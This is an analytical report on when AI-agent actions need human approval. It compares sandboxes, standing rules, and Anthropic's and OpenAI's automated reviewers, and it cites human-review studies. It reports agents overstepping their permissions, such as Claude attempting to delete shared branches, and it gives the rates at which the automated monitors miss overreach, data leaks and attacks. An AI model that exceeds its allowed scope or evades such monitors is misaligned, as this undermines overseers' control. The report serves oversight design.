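An AI-drafted document or action should wait for human approval if a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo and the reviewer has a realistic chance of spotting it. If nobody could spot the mistake by looking at the draft, approval adds little, and the company needs a different check or should stop the agent from taking that action. Most other items can go ahead within limits the company sets beforehand.

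### How to sort the items

If somebody can undo an error, it does damage only until they notice it. Anthropic lets its coding agent, Claude Code, edit files inside a project without any check, partly because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes later. A bank transfer is much harder to reverse. Some errors can be undone, but people may notice them too late. The importer could withdraw a false helmet certificate, but might not learn that it was false until a helmet failed.

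The possible loss can differ greatly from the price on the document. A $60,000 supply contract with an uncapped indemnity could cost the importer millions.

Losses to outsiders need special attention because the approver doesn't bear them. In the earlier example, a false certificate cost the manager $50 on average and everyone together $200,000, so the company, not each manager, should decide which items need checking. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who uses automated approval in every session but does not let it approve emails or Slack messages, which reach other people.

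A person may have to give an approval that has legal force, even when software would be more accurate. Someone who certifies helmets must take due care to find out whether the certificate is true, and some decisions about job applicants need meaningful human involvement. By contrast, approving an internal sales summary has almost no legal effect.

Finally, the company should ask whether the approver can detect the error, which is easy to overlook. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he weighs the time he saves against what the agent might get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be". These considerations cover almost everything in the checking rule except *d*, the chance that he would notice the mistake.

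### The manager's three items

The table uses invented figures to apply the checking rule, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, to the helmet manager's three items. It compares a three-minute read, about all a ten-minute queue allows, with a slower check designed for each item.

| | Supply contract | Helmet certificate | Payment to a new account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error, *p* | 5% | 3% | 2% |
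| Loss, including outsiders' losses, *L* | $100,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| Three-minute read: catch rate and cost | 10%, $3 | 5%, $3 | 1%, $3 |
| Average gain from that read | $497 | $297 | $9 |
| Slower check | a lawyer reads the contract | someone opens the test report and asks the laboratory | someone phones the supplier on a number already on file |
| Slower check: catch rate and cost | 70%, $465 | 95%, $20 | 90%, $15 |
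| Average gain from the slower check | $3,035 | $5,680 | $1,065 |
| Tier | review | verify | block |

The quick read passes the rule in all three cases. Almost any quick check passes when the stakes are high, so a company could use the rule to justify thousands of hurried approvals. It should instead compare the available checks and choose the one with the largest net benefit.

The contract belongs in a review tier, where a competent person reads the draft and decides whether to approve it. Nearly everything the reader needs is in the text, and a lawyer who spends 3.1 hours on it, at $150 an hour, has a good chance of finding the indemnity.

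The certificate belongs in a verify tier, where someone must confirm a particular fact from a source other than the draft before anyone signs. For this certificate, the fact to confirm is whether this year's model passed its tests.

The agent should not be able to pay a new account. If it could, a forged email might fool it, and the only remaining protection would be a manager reviewing a payment order that looks normal. An employee in the finance department should phone the supplier to confirm the details, then add the account. New accounts are rare, so this takes little time.

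Later payments to the same account can then go ahead automatically, up to a limit, if software matches each invoice to an order and a delivery. If the chance of a wrong account falls to one in 10,000, even the $15 phone call would prevent an average loss of only $5.40.

The three slower checks take about three hours and 40 minutes in total, so even a conscientious manager could not have done them in ten minutes.

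### Sandboxes and hard limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, websites and accounts an agent can reach. According to *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with network access off and can typically change only the current workspace. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI lets the agent contact expected websites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

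A hard limit bans an action outright. Anthropic designed its automated check never to approve sending code or passwords to an untrusted destination, even if the user asks. To send them anyway, the user has to turn off the check or run the command personally. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro ban recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything inside it.

These limits work as well on the five-hundredth request as on the first, because they don't depend on anyone's attention. But someone has to update them whenever the agent needs a new tool, and they cannot check the quality of permitted work. An agent confined to the importer's certificate folder could still write a false certificate.

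### Standing rules

A standing rule permits a category of actions in advance, such as paying invoices below $500 from existing suppliers. It saves the approver from answering the same question repeatedly, but people often write rules that are far too broad.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which amounts to letting it do almost anything. Among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules stopped fewer overreaching actions.

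These users were probably trying to stop annoying prompts, and a broad rule does that fastest. A company can get better rules by having someone other than the busy approver write them. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, recommends permitting specific commands, such as one that runs a project's tests. Rules for payments also need a cap on total spending, since an agent with a $500 limit per payment could otherwise make 100 payments of $499.

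The World Economic Forum has proposed a standard form for such rules, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* describes it as a single record of what an agent may do, under what conditions, and who oversees it. The company can widen the permissions if the agent proves reliable and narrow them if it doesn't. This is sensible as long as the company judges reliability by checking a sample of the agent's work.

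### Approving a plan instead of each step

An agent can also describe the whole task before starting and ask for one approval. Claude Code's users seem to give plans more thought than individual permission prompts, since they reject far more of the plans. Desai and Riedl similarly propose that agents explain their plans before acting so that users can catch problems early, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

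Suppose the agent has to prepare certificates for 40 helmet models, and its plan includes the step "For each model, attach the most recent test report on file." A manager who knows that some tests are late could change this to "attach this year's report, and stop if there isn't one". This correction could prevent several false certificates, and is much easier than finding each one later.

Approving a plan is only useful if the agent has to follow it. Software can require new approval before the agent uses a tool, spends money or contacts someone that the plan did not mention. This works poorly when the plan is vague. In one incident described by Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a software project). Claude tried to delete branches from the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

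A plan also cannot include facts that emerge later. "Pay the supplier's outstanding invoices" may look harmless when a manager approves it, but an invoice could then arrive with a new account number. A manager can authorise 40 actions by approving a plan but cannot certify 40 helmets that way, because each certificate is a separate claim about a test.

### How Anthropic's auto mode decides

Automated review uses a second AI system to approve or block the agent's actions. Anthropic's version is called auto mode. Anthropic describes the following steps:

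1. A scanner examines the web pages, files and other material that the agent receives from its tools. If something looks like a hidden instruction from an attacker, the scanner adds a warning for the agent.
2. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions covered by the user's narrow standing rules. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any program.
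3. Edits to files inside the project go ahead.
4. A classifier, which is an AI model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block", examines everything else. It first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
5. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the action again and reasons at greater length. It applies more than 20 rules against things like deleting data or disabling security logs, then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action.
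6. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
7. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops and asks a person. If the agent is running without a user interface, the system ends the process.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This makes it harder for the agent's arguments, or instructions an attacker has hidden in a file, to cause a bad decision. The disadvantage is that the classifier may lack the information to trace a detail to its source. For example, it couldn't tell whether the agent had copied an account number from a contract or made it up.

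The second look greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through.

| Test | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overstepping missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous oversteps. The quick decision alone would raise about 849 false alarms and miss fewer than one dangerous action on average. Both stages together would raise about 40 false alarms and miss about 1.7 dangerous actions. The second stage avoids about 800 false alarms for each extra dangerous action it allows. That may be a good trade for a programmer who has backups, but a bank might accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous actions.

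The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, reportedly found a much higher miss rate when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Clear instructions may therefore matter as much as a better classifier.

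Anthropic has since hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to design attacks on the system. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic changed the classifier. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded even without auto mode, so the result is mostly due to the models rather than the automated check.

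### OpenAI's version

In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar system for Codex, called Auto-review, which relies more heavily on the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and blocked seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the blocked actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three.

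| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead without review | reading, file edits in the project, narrow standing rules | anything the sandbox and standing rules permit |
| What the reviewer sees | the user's messages and the agent's actions | these, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant material from its tools |
| When repeated blocks stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
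| Overstepping missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

The miss rates are not directly comparable, because OpenAI invented its test cases and Anthropic collected real ones. OpenAI's reviewer has more information and can look things up, which should help it judge unusual requests, but it is also exposed to more text that could mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled it into approving commands.

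If OpenAI's Auto-review blocks an action and the user disagrees, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, which Auto-review then examines again. The approval does not extend to similar actions. This is a good use of human judgment because the user considers a rare, specific disagreement instead of hundreds of routine requests.

Neither system is designed to check whether a document is true. Writing a false certificate into the right folder is an ordinary file edit, which both would normally allow. To catch it, the importer would need a reviewer that compares the certificate with the laboratory's own records.

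### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had begun requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. Amazon's shopping site and app had just been down for nearly six hours, according to a repost of the report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. An internal briefing linked AI-assisted changes to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

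Amazon disputed this, telling Fortune (2026) that it had no such sign-off requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon blamed the AI-related incident on an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information.

If Amazon is right about the cause, having senior engineers review only AI-written code would not have prevented the incident. A more useful rule would have based review on how much damage a change could do, regardless of who or what wrote it. It would also have spared senior engineers from reviewing AI-assisted changes that could do little harm.

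Amazon also reportedly began a 90-day "code safety reset" (Legal Insurrection, *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*). By June, its top security engineer was arguing that human approval of AI actions does not work well because "Humans are not terribly consistent" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). In November, Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*). No public figures seem to show whether senior sign-off, if Amazon introduced it, reduced outages.

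### Traffic lights and a list of forbidden acts

Companies can set limits on what their own agents may do, but a supplier or customer usually cannot see those limits. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes EU contract rules under which an agent's commitments would by default bind the company that deployed it, even if nobody had reviewed them. The company could not rely on its internal limits to avoid a commitment unless the other side knew or should have known about them.

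A company would make its agent's limits visible by assigning it a standard grade of authority, which people would see as a traffic-light colour and other machines would read as a digital certificate. Hacker and Holweg apply this to Air Canada's chatbot. The airline could have labelled it as able to provide information and sell ordinary tickets but not to grant discounts. Any discount the chatbot promised would then have been void.

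This would work well between companies. In Hoffman and McCormack's example of 12,000 weekend purchases, the agent's certificate could have shown suppliers' systems that the agent had no authority to accept indemnities. The company would then have had a much better argument against the indemnities, at least until its staff accepted the goods on Monday. The proposal would help consumers less. Few people read standard terms, and many would not notice a coloured label, so an airline could use one to escape promises that its customers reasonably believed.

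Hacker and Holweg also want a statutory list of transactions that AI agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. It could include selling a company's core assets, changing its corporate structure and making commitments above a set value, such as €1 million. German law already denies even a human agent with general authority the power to sell the whole business or its land.

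A short list like this would prevent some disasters without interfering much with ordinary trade. But a price limit would miss the helmet contract, whose main danger is an indemnity with no stated value. Adding uncapped liabilities to the list would help. *The Interposition Problem*, a contributed piece on the European Commission's Futurium website, goes much further and would keep all "binding contractual commitments" for people. That would rule out most AI purchasing agents, since even buying a box of pens creates a binding contract.

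### The AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* takes a different approach, defining an agent's authority in advance and keeping records of what the agent does. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to its official record. It covers agents that act for users on large online platforms, so it would not apply to most of the importer's internal work.

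The June discussion draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) defines a covered agent as one that the user has expressly authorised in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The agent must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations. It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, unless the user has told it to delete them. It cannot pass its authority to another company's AI without the user's specific permission. Users cannot waive these duties, so a provider could not remove them through its terms.

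The bill does not require the user to approve each purchase, which seems right given how poorly people perform when they have to approve many small actions. But records mostly help after something has gone wrong, and the bill does not settle who then pays. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not specify when an agent can legally bind its user or how to divide losses among users, sellers, platforms and agent providers. A user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a very expensive one would have a record of the booking, but might still have to pay for it. Hacker and Holweg's proposal is clearer about who pays, although it would often be the user.

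### If fewer people approve, who is accountable?

The main objection to reducing approvals is that it might leave nobody responsible when an agent causes harm. A signature identifies someone whom a court, an employer or an injured person can hold to account. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that every act by an agent must be traceable to an accountable legal person. Without individual approvals, a company could blame the software, the vendor could blame the company's settings, and the person who chose those settings might have left the company.

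But when nobody can perform an approval properly, requiring it exposes the approver to blame without giving them control, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If the manager approves a payment order that looks normal and the account turns out to be a thief's, the company can blame the manager but has done nothing to prevent the next theft.

Someone can also be accountable for an AI system's actions without approving each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering each AI system to an identified legal person and having software check every action against the authority that person has granted. A company can similarly name the person responsible for each tier. At the importer, the head of finance could answer for the list of approved accounts and the payment limits, much as executives answer for a company's financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

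The objection is stronger in criminal law. Someone who set a payment limit in January doesn't know about a fraudulent payment in June, so requiring fewer approvals could leave fewer people with the knowledge that many offences require. However, a manager who trusts the agent and clicks "approve" doesn't know about the fraud either, so little is lost by removing that step. Removing a lawyer's review of a contract could lose much more.

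The person named also needs the power to change the limits and enough time to check whether they work. If the importer makes its head of finance responsible for the agent's payments but only the software vendor can change the settings, the importer has just moved the blame to someone more senior.

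## What should an approver see, do and record?

An approver should see the few facts that determine whether an item is safe to release, next to evidence that did not come from the agent. They should check those facts and record which ones they checked. Researchers have tested few of the usual review aids on AI drafts, and some aids that people like don't help them find more errors.

### A better display that caught no more errors

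*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company. The agent's normal display lists its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visited.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. They found the display long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it, and only three participants noticed.

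The second study compared three summaries of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited answer linked statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process.

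For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the agent's record. The counts in this table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Normal display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
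| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved time, but people recognised no more errors with it. The two extra correct judgements came from people who no longer rejected good answers. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident about it with the new display. The ticks may partly explain this, because they were based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly counted a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick.

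A company should test a display by counting how many known errors people catch with it. If it had only timed its approvers or asked whether they felt confident, it would have called this display a success. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the list of assumptions still seems worth keeping. If the list included "assumes that last year's test report covers this year's model", the helmet manager would know exactly what to check. The agent would first have to recognise that it was making an assumption.

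### Sources, marked changes and checklists

Linking each claim to its source makes checking quicker, but only for people who open the links. Some participants in the second study accepted wrong answers because supporting evidence was on the screen, without checking all of it. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught every planted error on the lines it looked up, but with a single look-up it chose the faulty line only about twice as often as chance. The company should therefore decide in advance which sources an approver must open. The links should lead to the original record, such as the laboratory's own report, because the agent's quotation from it could be wrong.

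Marked changes would help most with contracts. If software compares the supplier's new draft with the last signed version, the indemnity will stand out. The software should compare the two texts directly, since an agent's description of the changes can leave one out. There seems to be no published test of how many errors this comparison catches in AI drafts, and it cannot reveal a bad clause carried over from the old contract. In the helmet certificate, the warning sign is that the test report has not changed.

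Checklists can draw attention to missing information, which is otherwise hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages also missed omissions, but about as often as they missed other errors.

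But people often skip checklist items. *Opioid Room of Horrors* reports a hospital simulation with planted errors in which participants completed a median of one of the seven items on a double-check list. A vague instruction is even easier to ignore. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed invented material even though a law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. "Does the indemnity have a cap?" is a better checklist item than "Verify the contract", because the approver has to find the indemnity clause to answer it.

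### Thinking before seeing the draft

Cognitive forcing means making people think about a question before they can accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this by asking people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others first had to make their own decision, click a button or wait 30 seconds.

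When the AI was wrong, people named the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 27% of the time if they were in the forcing groups. People with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Over all the questions, the forcing groups did about as well as those who saw the suggestion immediately.

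It is less clear what to ask people. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. People who answered questions about the plan's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. Those who answered "what if" questions about changing a step accepted the most, yet participants rated these questions as more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than no questions.

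An approver can't form an independent view of every clause without redoing most of the drafting. But the helmet manager could spend a minute writing down who should pay if a manufacturing defect injures a cyclist, and then look for the answer in the contract.

### Does a second reviewer help?

If two reviewers' misses are independent, the chance that both miss an error is the product of their miss rates, *m*₁ × *m*₂. Two people who each catch 30% of errors would together miss 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and catch 51%. If they tend to miss the same errors, the chance that both miss one is higher:

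joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

Here *r* is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation, *r* | Errors both miss | Errors at least one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 49% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 70% | 30% |

Two checkers can work almost independently if the second doesn't see the first's decision. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked volunteers to search 320 images for rare target letters. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, and pairs working separately found 70.9%. The members of those pairs individually found about 50% and 46%, so together they would have found 73% if their misses were independent. The pairs also took about twice as much time and raised nearly twice as many false alarms. In a second experiment, the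 second searchers saw marks that they thought the first had made, and they spent less time on each image than the first searchers did.

Hospitals have had less success with two-person checks. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines given with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that a later systematic review found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates.

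One reason may be that the second person often doesn't really check. In the children's wards described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, two nurses had to sign for each medicine, but the process was "performative at best". *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 cases the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without realising it was wrong.

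The second reviewer can be an AI, preferably a different model from the one that wrote the draft. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family share blind spots, so two of them may miss almost as much as one. Litvak's results fit this. Running the same model three times revealed no extra errors, while the best single system caught 71 and all the systems combined caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and one system made 704 comments on the ten papers, which somebody would have to sort through.

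### Limits on volume and rotation

If a proper check takes 15 minutes and the manager has two hours a day for approvals, the limit is eight items a day. Without a limit, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), overloaded reviewers keep approving items and reporting normal output, so the institution still appears to work. Any further items should wait or go to someone else, and the agent should stop producing more when the queue is full.

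Nobody has established how many approvals a person can handle well. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. But in Cymek's first experiment, volunteers cut their average time per image from 8.8 to 6.9 seconds during the session without a clear fall in the number of targets they found.

The case for rotating approvers is even less certain. Someone who checks the same thing repeatedly can persuade themselves that checking is unnecessary. One nurse on the children's wards asked why the whole process was needed when the dose had not changed in three shifts. A new approver would have less reason to think checking is unnecessary, but would also know less about what a normal item looks like. A company that rotates approvers should give them a list of expected values, such as suppliers' usual terms and account numbers.

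Approvers could also divide the work by type of error. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person searched for a different kind. At the importer, one person could check facts and another could check money. The drawback is that only one person would then be looking for each type of error.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

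Airports routinely test baggage screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives or bombs to some X-rays of real bags. The software gives screeners feedback and records how many of these images they found. At many airports, EU rules require anyone below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Screeners at the airport in the study found 88% of the added images.

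*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes similar tests for the people who review alerts about AI agents inside AI companies. It reports that nobody has published such a test, although the companies have begun testing their automated monitors this way.

A company could test its approvers as follows:

1. Someone outside the approval team copies real drafts and adds one error to each copy, such as a changed account number or a missing "not".
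2. Software puts the copies into the ordinary queue at unpredictable times. It prevents their release whatever the approver clicks.
3. The approver decides as usual. The test counts as a catch only if they identify the planted error, since they might have rejected the draft for another reason.
4. The software reveals the error and replaces the copy with the real draft.

Suppose approvers find 12 of 40 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. Its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40), or about 7.2 percentage points, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 16% to 44%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives 18% to 45%. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 320 planted errors.

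The company can also use the result to estimate how many real errors got through. If the approvers found nine real errors in the same period, there were probably about 30 in total, and they missed about 21. The Wilson interval gives a range of 11 to 41 missed errors. These estimates assume that the real errors were as easy to find as the planted ones.

That assumption may be wrong. Professional screeners rated 34% of the airport's test images as containing a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, and people may recognise artificial errors for similar reasons. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also warns that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so test results probably overstate how much they normally catch.

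Planted errors can also improve people's performance, but mainly on similar errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had volunteers look for two letters. In one experiment, adding test items raised detection of the letter that appeared in most of them from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. A company that plants only false account numbers may therefore do little to help its approvers find bad indemnity clauses.

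Small tests are a poor basis for disciplining individuals. Someone who finds three of ten errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 11% to 60%.

### What the record should say

Williams points out that a lawyer's certification shows that a review took place but not that it was effective. A useful record describes the check itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies track what kind of human review an output received, how much AI helped, what defects it had and when people found them. For the helmet certificate, the importer could record:

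| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| What was checked | model name, test date and result |
| By whom | the quality manager |
| Against which source | the report that the laboratory sent directly to the quality manager |
| For how long | 14 minutes |
| Help from AI | none |
| What was left unchecked | the factory's address |

Software can fill in the time, but the reviewer should name the source and anything left unchecked. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* warns that a record of a completed double-check does not mean the check was independent. So if there were two reviewers, the record should also show whether the second saw the first one's answer.

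With these details, a reviewer can sign off on only what they checked, such as "I compared the test result with the laboratory's report. I did not check the factory's address." A colleague then knows what is left to check. But an internal note does not limit what the company promises to outsiders. The regulator will read the certificate as covering everything it states, and the supplier can rely on a signed contract even if the manager noted privately that nobody had read the indemnity. Someone therefore needs to check every important point before the final signature.

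### When an honest record becomes evidence

Suppose the manager signs even though the record reads "test report not opened", and a cyclist is later injured. That entry could help prove a lack of due care, but would not by itself prove knowledge. An entry reading "Report seems to be for last year's model, no time to check" would be much more damaging, because it records a specific suspicion.

A company might respond by keeping no records, but careful approvers would then find it harder to prove that they were careful. It might instead encourage people to tick every box, but a false tick is another false statement, and the computer's logs may show that nobody opened the report.

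The company should assume that an opponent may read its records. Williams notes that at least one New York court has given a litigant's AI prompts conditional protection as trial preparation. Routine approval records seem less likely to qualify, because people make them before there is any dispute.

The safest approach is to hold the release when an important check is missing. If the reviewer enters "test report" under "left unchecked", the software should hold the certificate and send it to someone who can check the report. The record then shows that the company noticed the gap and dealt with it. The company should also act on the results of planted-error tests, because if it measures a catch rate of 30% and changes nothing, it has documented that its review is weak.

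### The manager's three items, redesigned

The supply contract needs a full review, the certificate needs a fact confirmed from an outside source, and the agent should not be able to pay a new account. The importer could combine the measures above as follows.

For the supply contract:

1. Before the draft opens, the manager writes down who should pay if a manufacturing defect injures a cyclist. The manager writes "the supplier".
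2. Software compares the draft with the last signed contract and marks every change.
3. A lawyer reads the whole contract without seeing the manager's answer or the agent's summary. The checklist asks who covers manufacturing defects and whether there is a cap. The lawyer writes "the importer, no cap".
4. The software shows the two answers together. The manager asks the supplier to change the clause, or records why the company accepts it.

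For the certificate:

1. The quality manager gets the test report directly from the laboratory.
2. Without seeing the agent's draft, the quality manager enters the model name, test date and result in a form.
3. The software compares the form with the certificate. The model names do not match, so it offers no "approve" button.
4. The quality manager asks the laboratory about this year's model and learns that nobody has tested it, so the certificate stays on hold.

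For the payment:

1. The agent prepares the payment but cannot add the account or send the money.
2. A finance employee phones the supplier on a number already on file and writes down the account number before looking at the invoice.
3. If the two numbers differ, the company stops the payment and investigates. If they match, the employee adds the account and records the call.
4. A second employee confirms that the helmets have arrived and releases the payment.

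The importer won't know how well this works until it tests it with planted errors, including a missing "not", an old test report and a changed account number. Even a good version will take hours of other people's time. In the original ten minutes, the manager could answer the question about defects and send the other two items to the right people. Anything unfinished after that should stay on hold.
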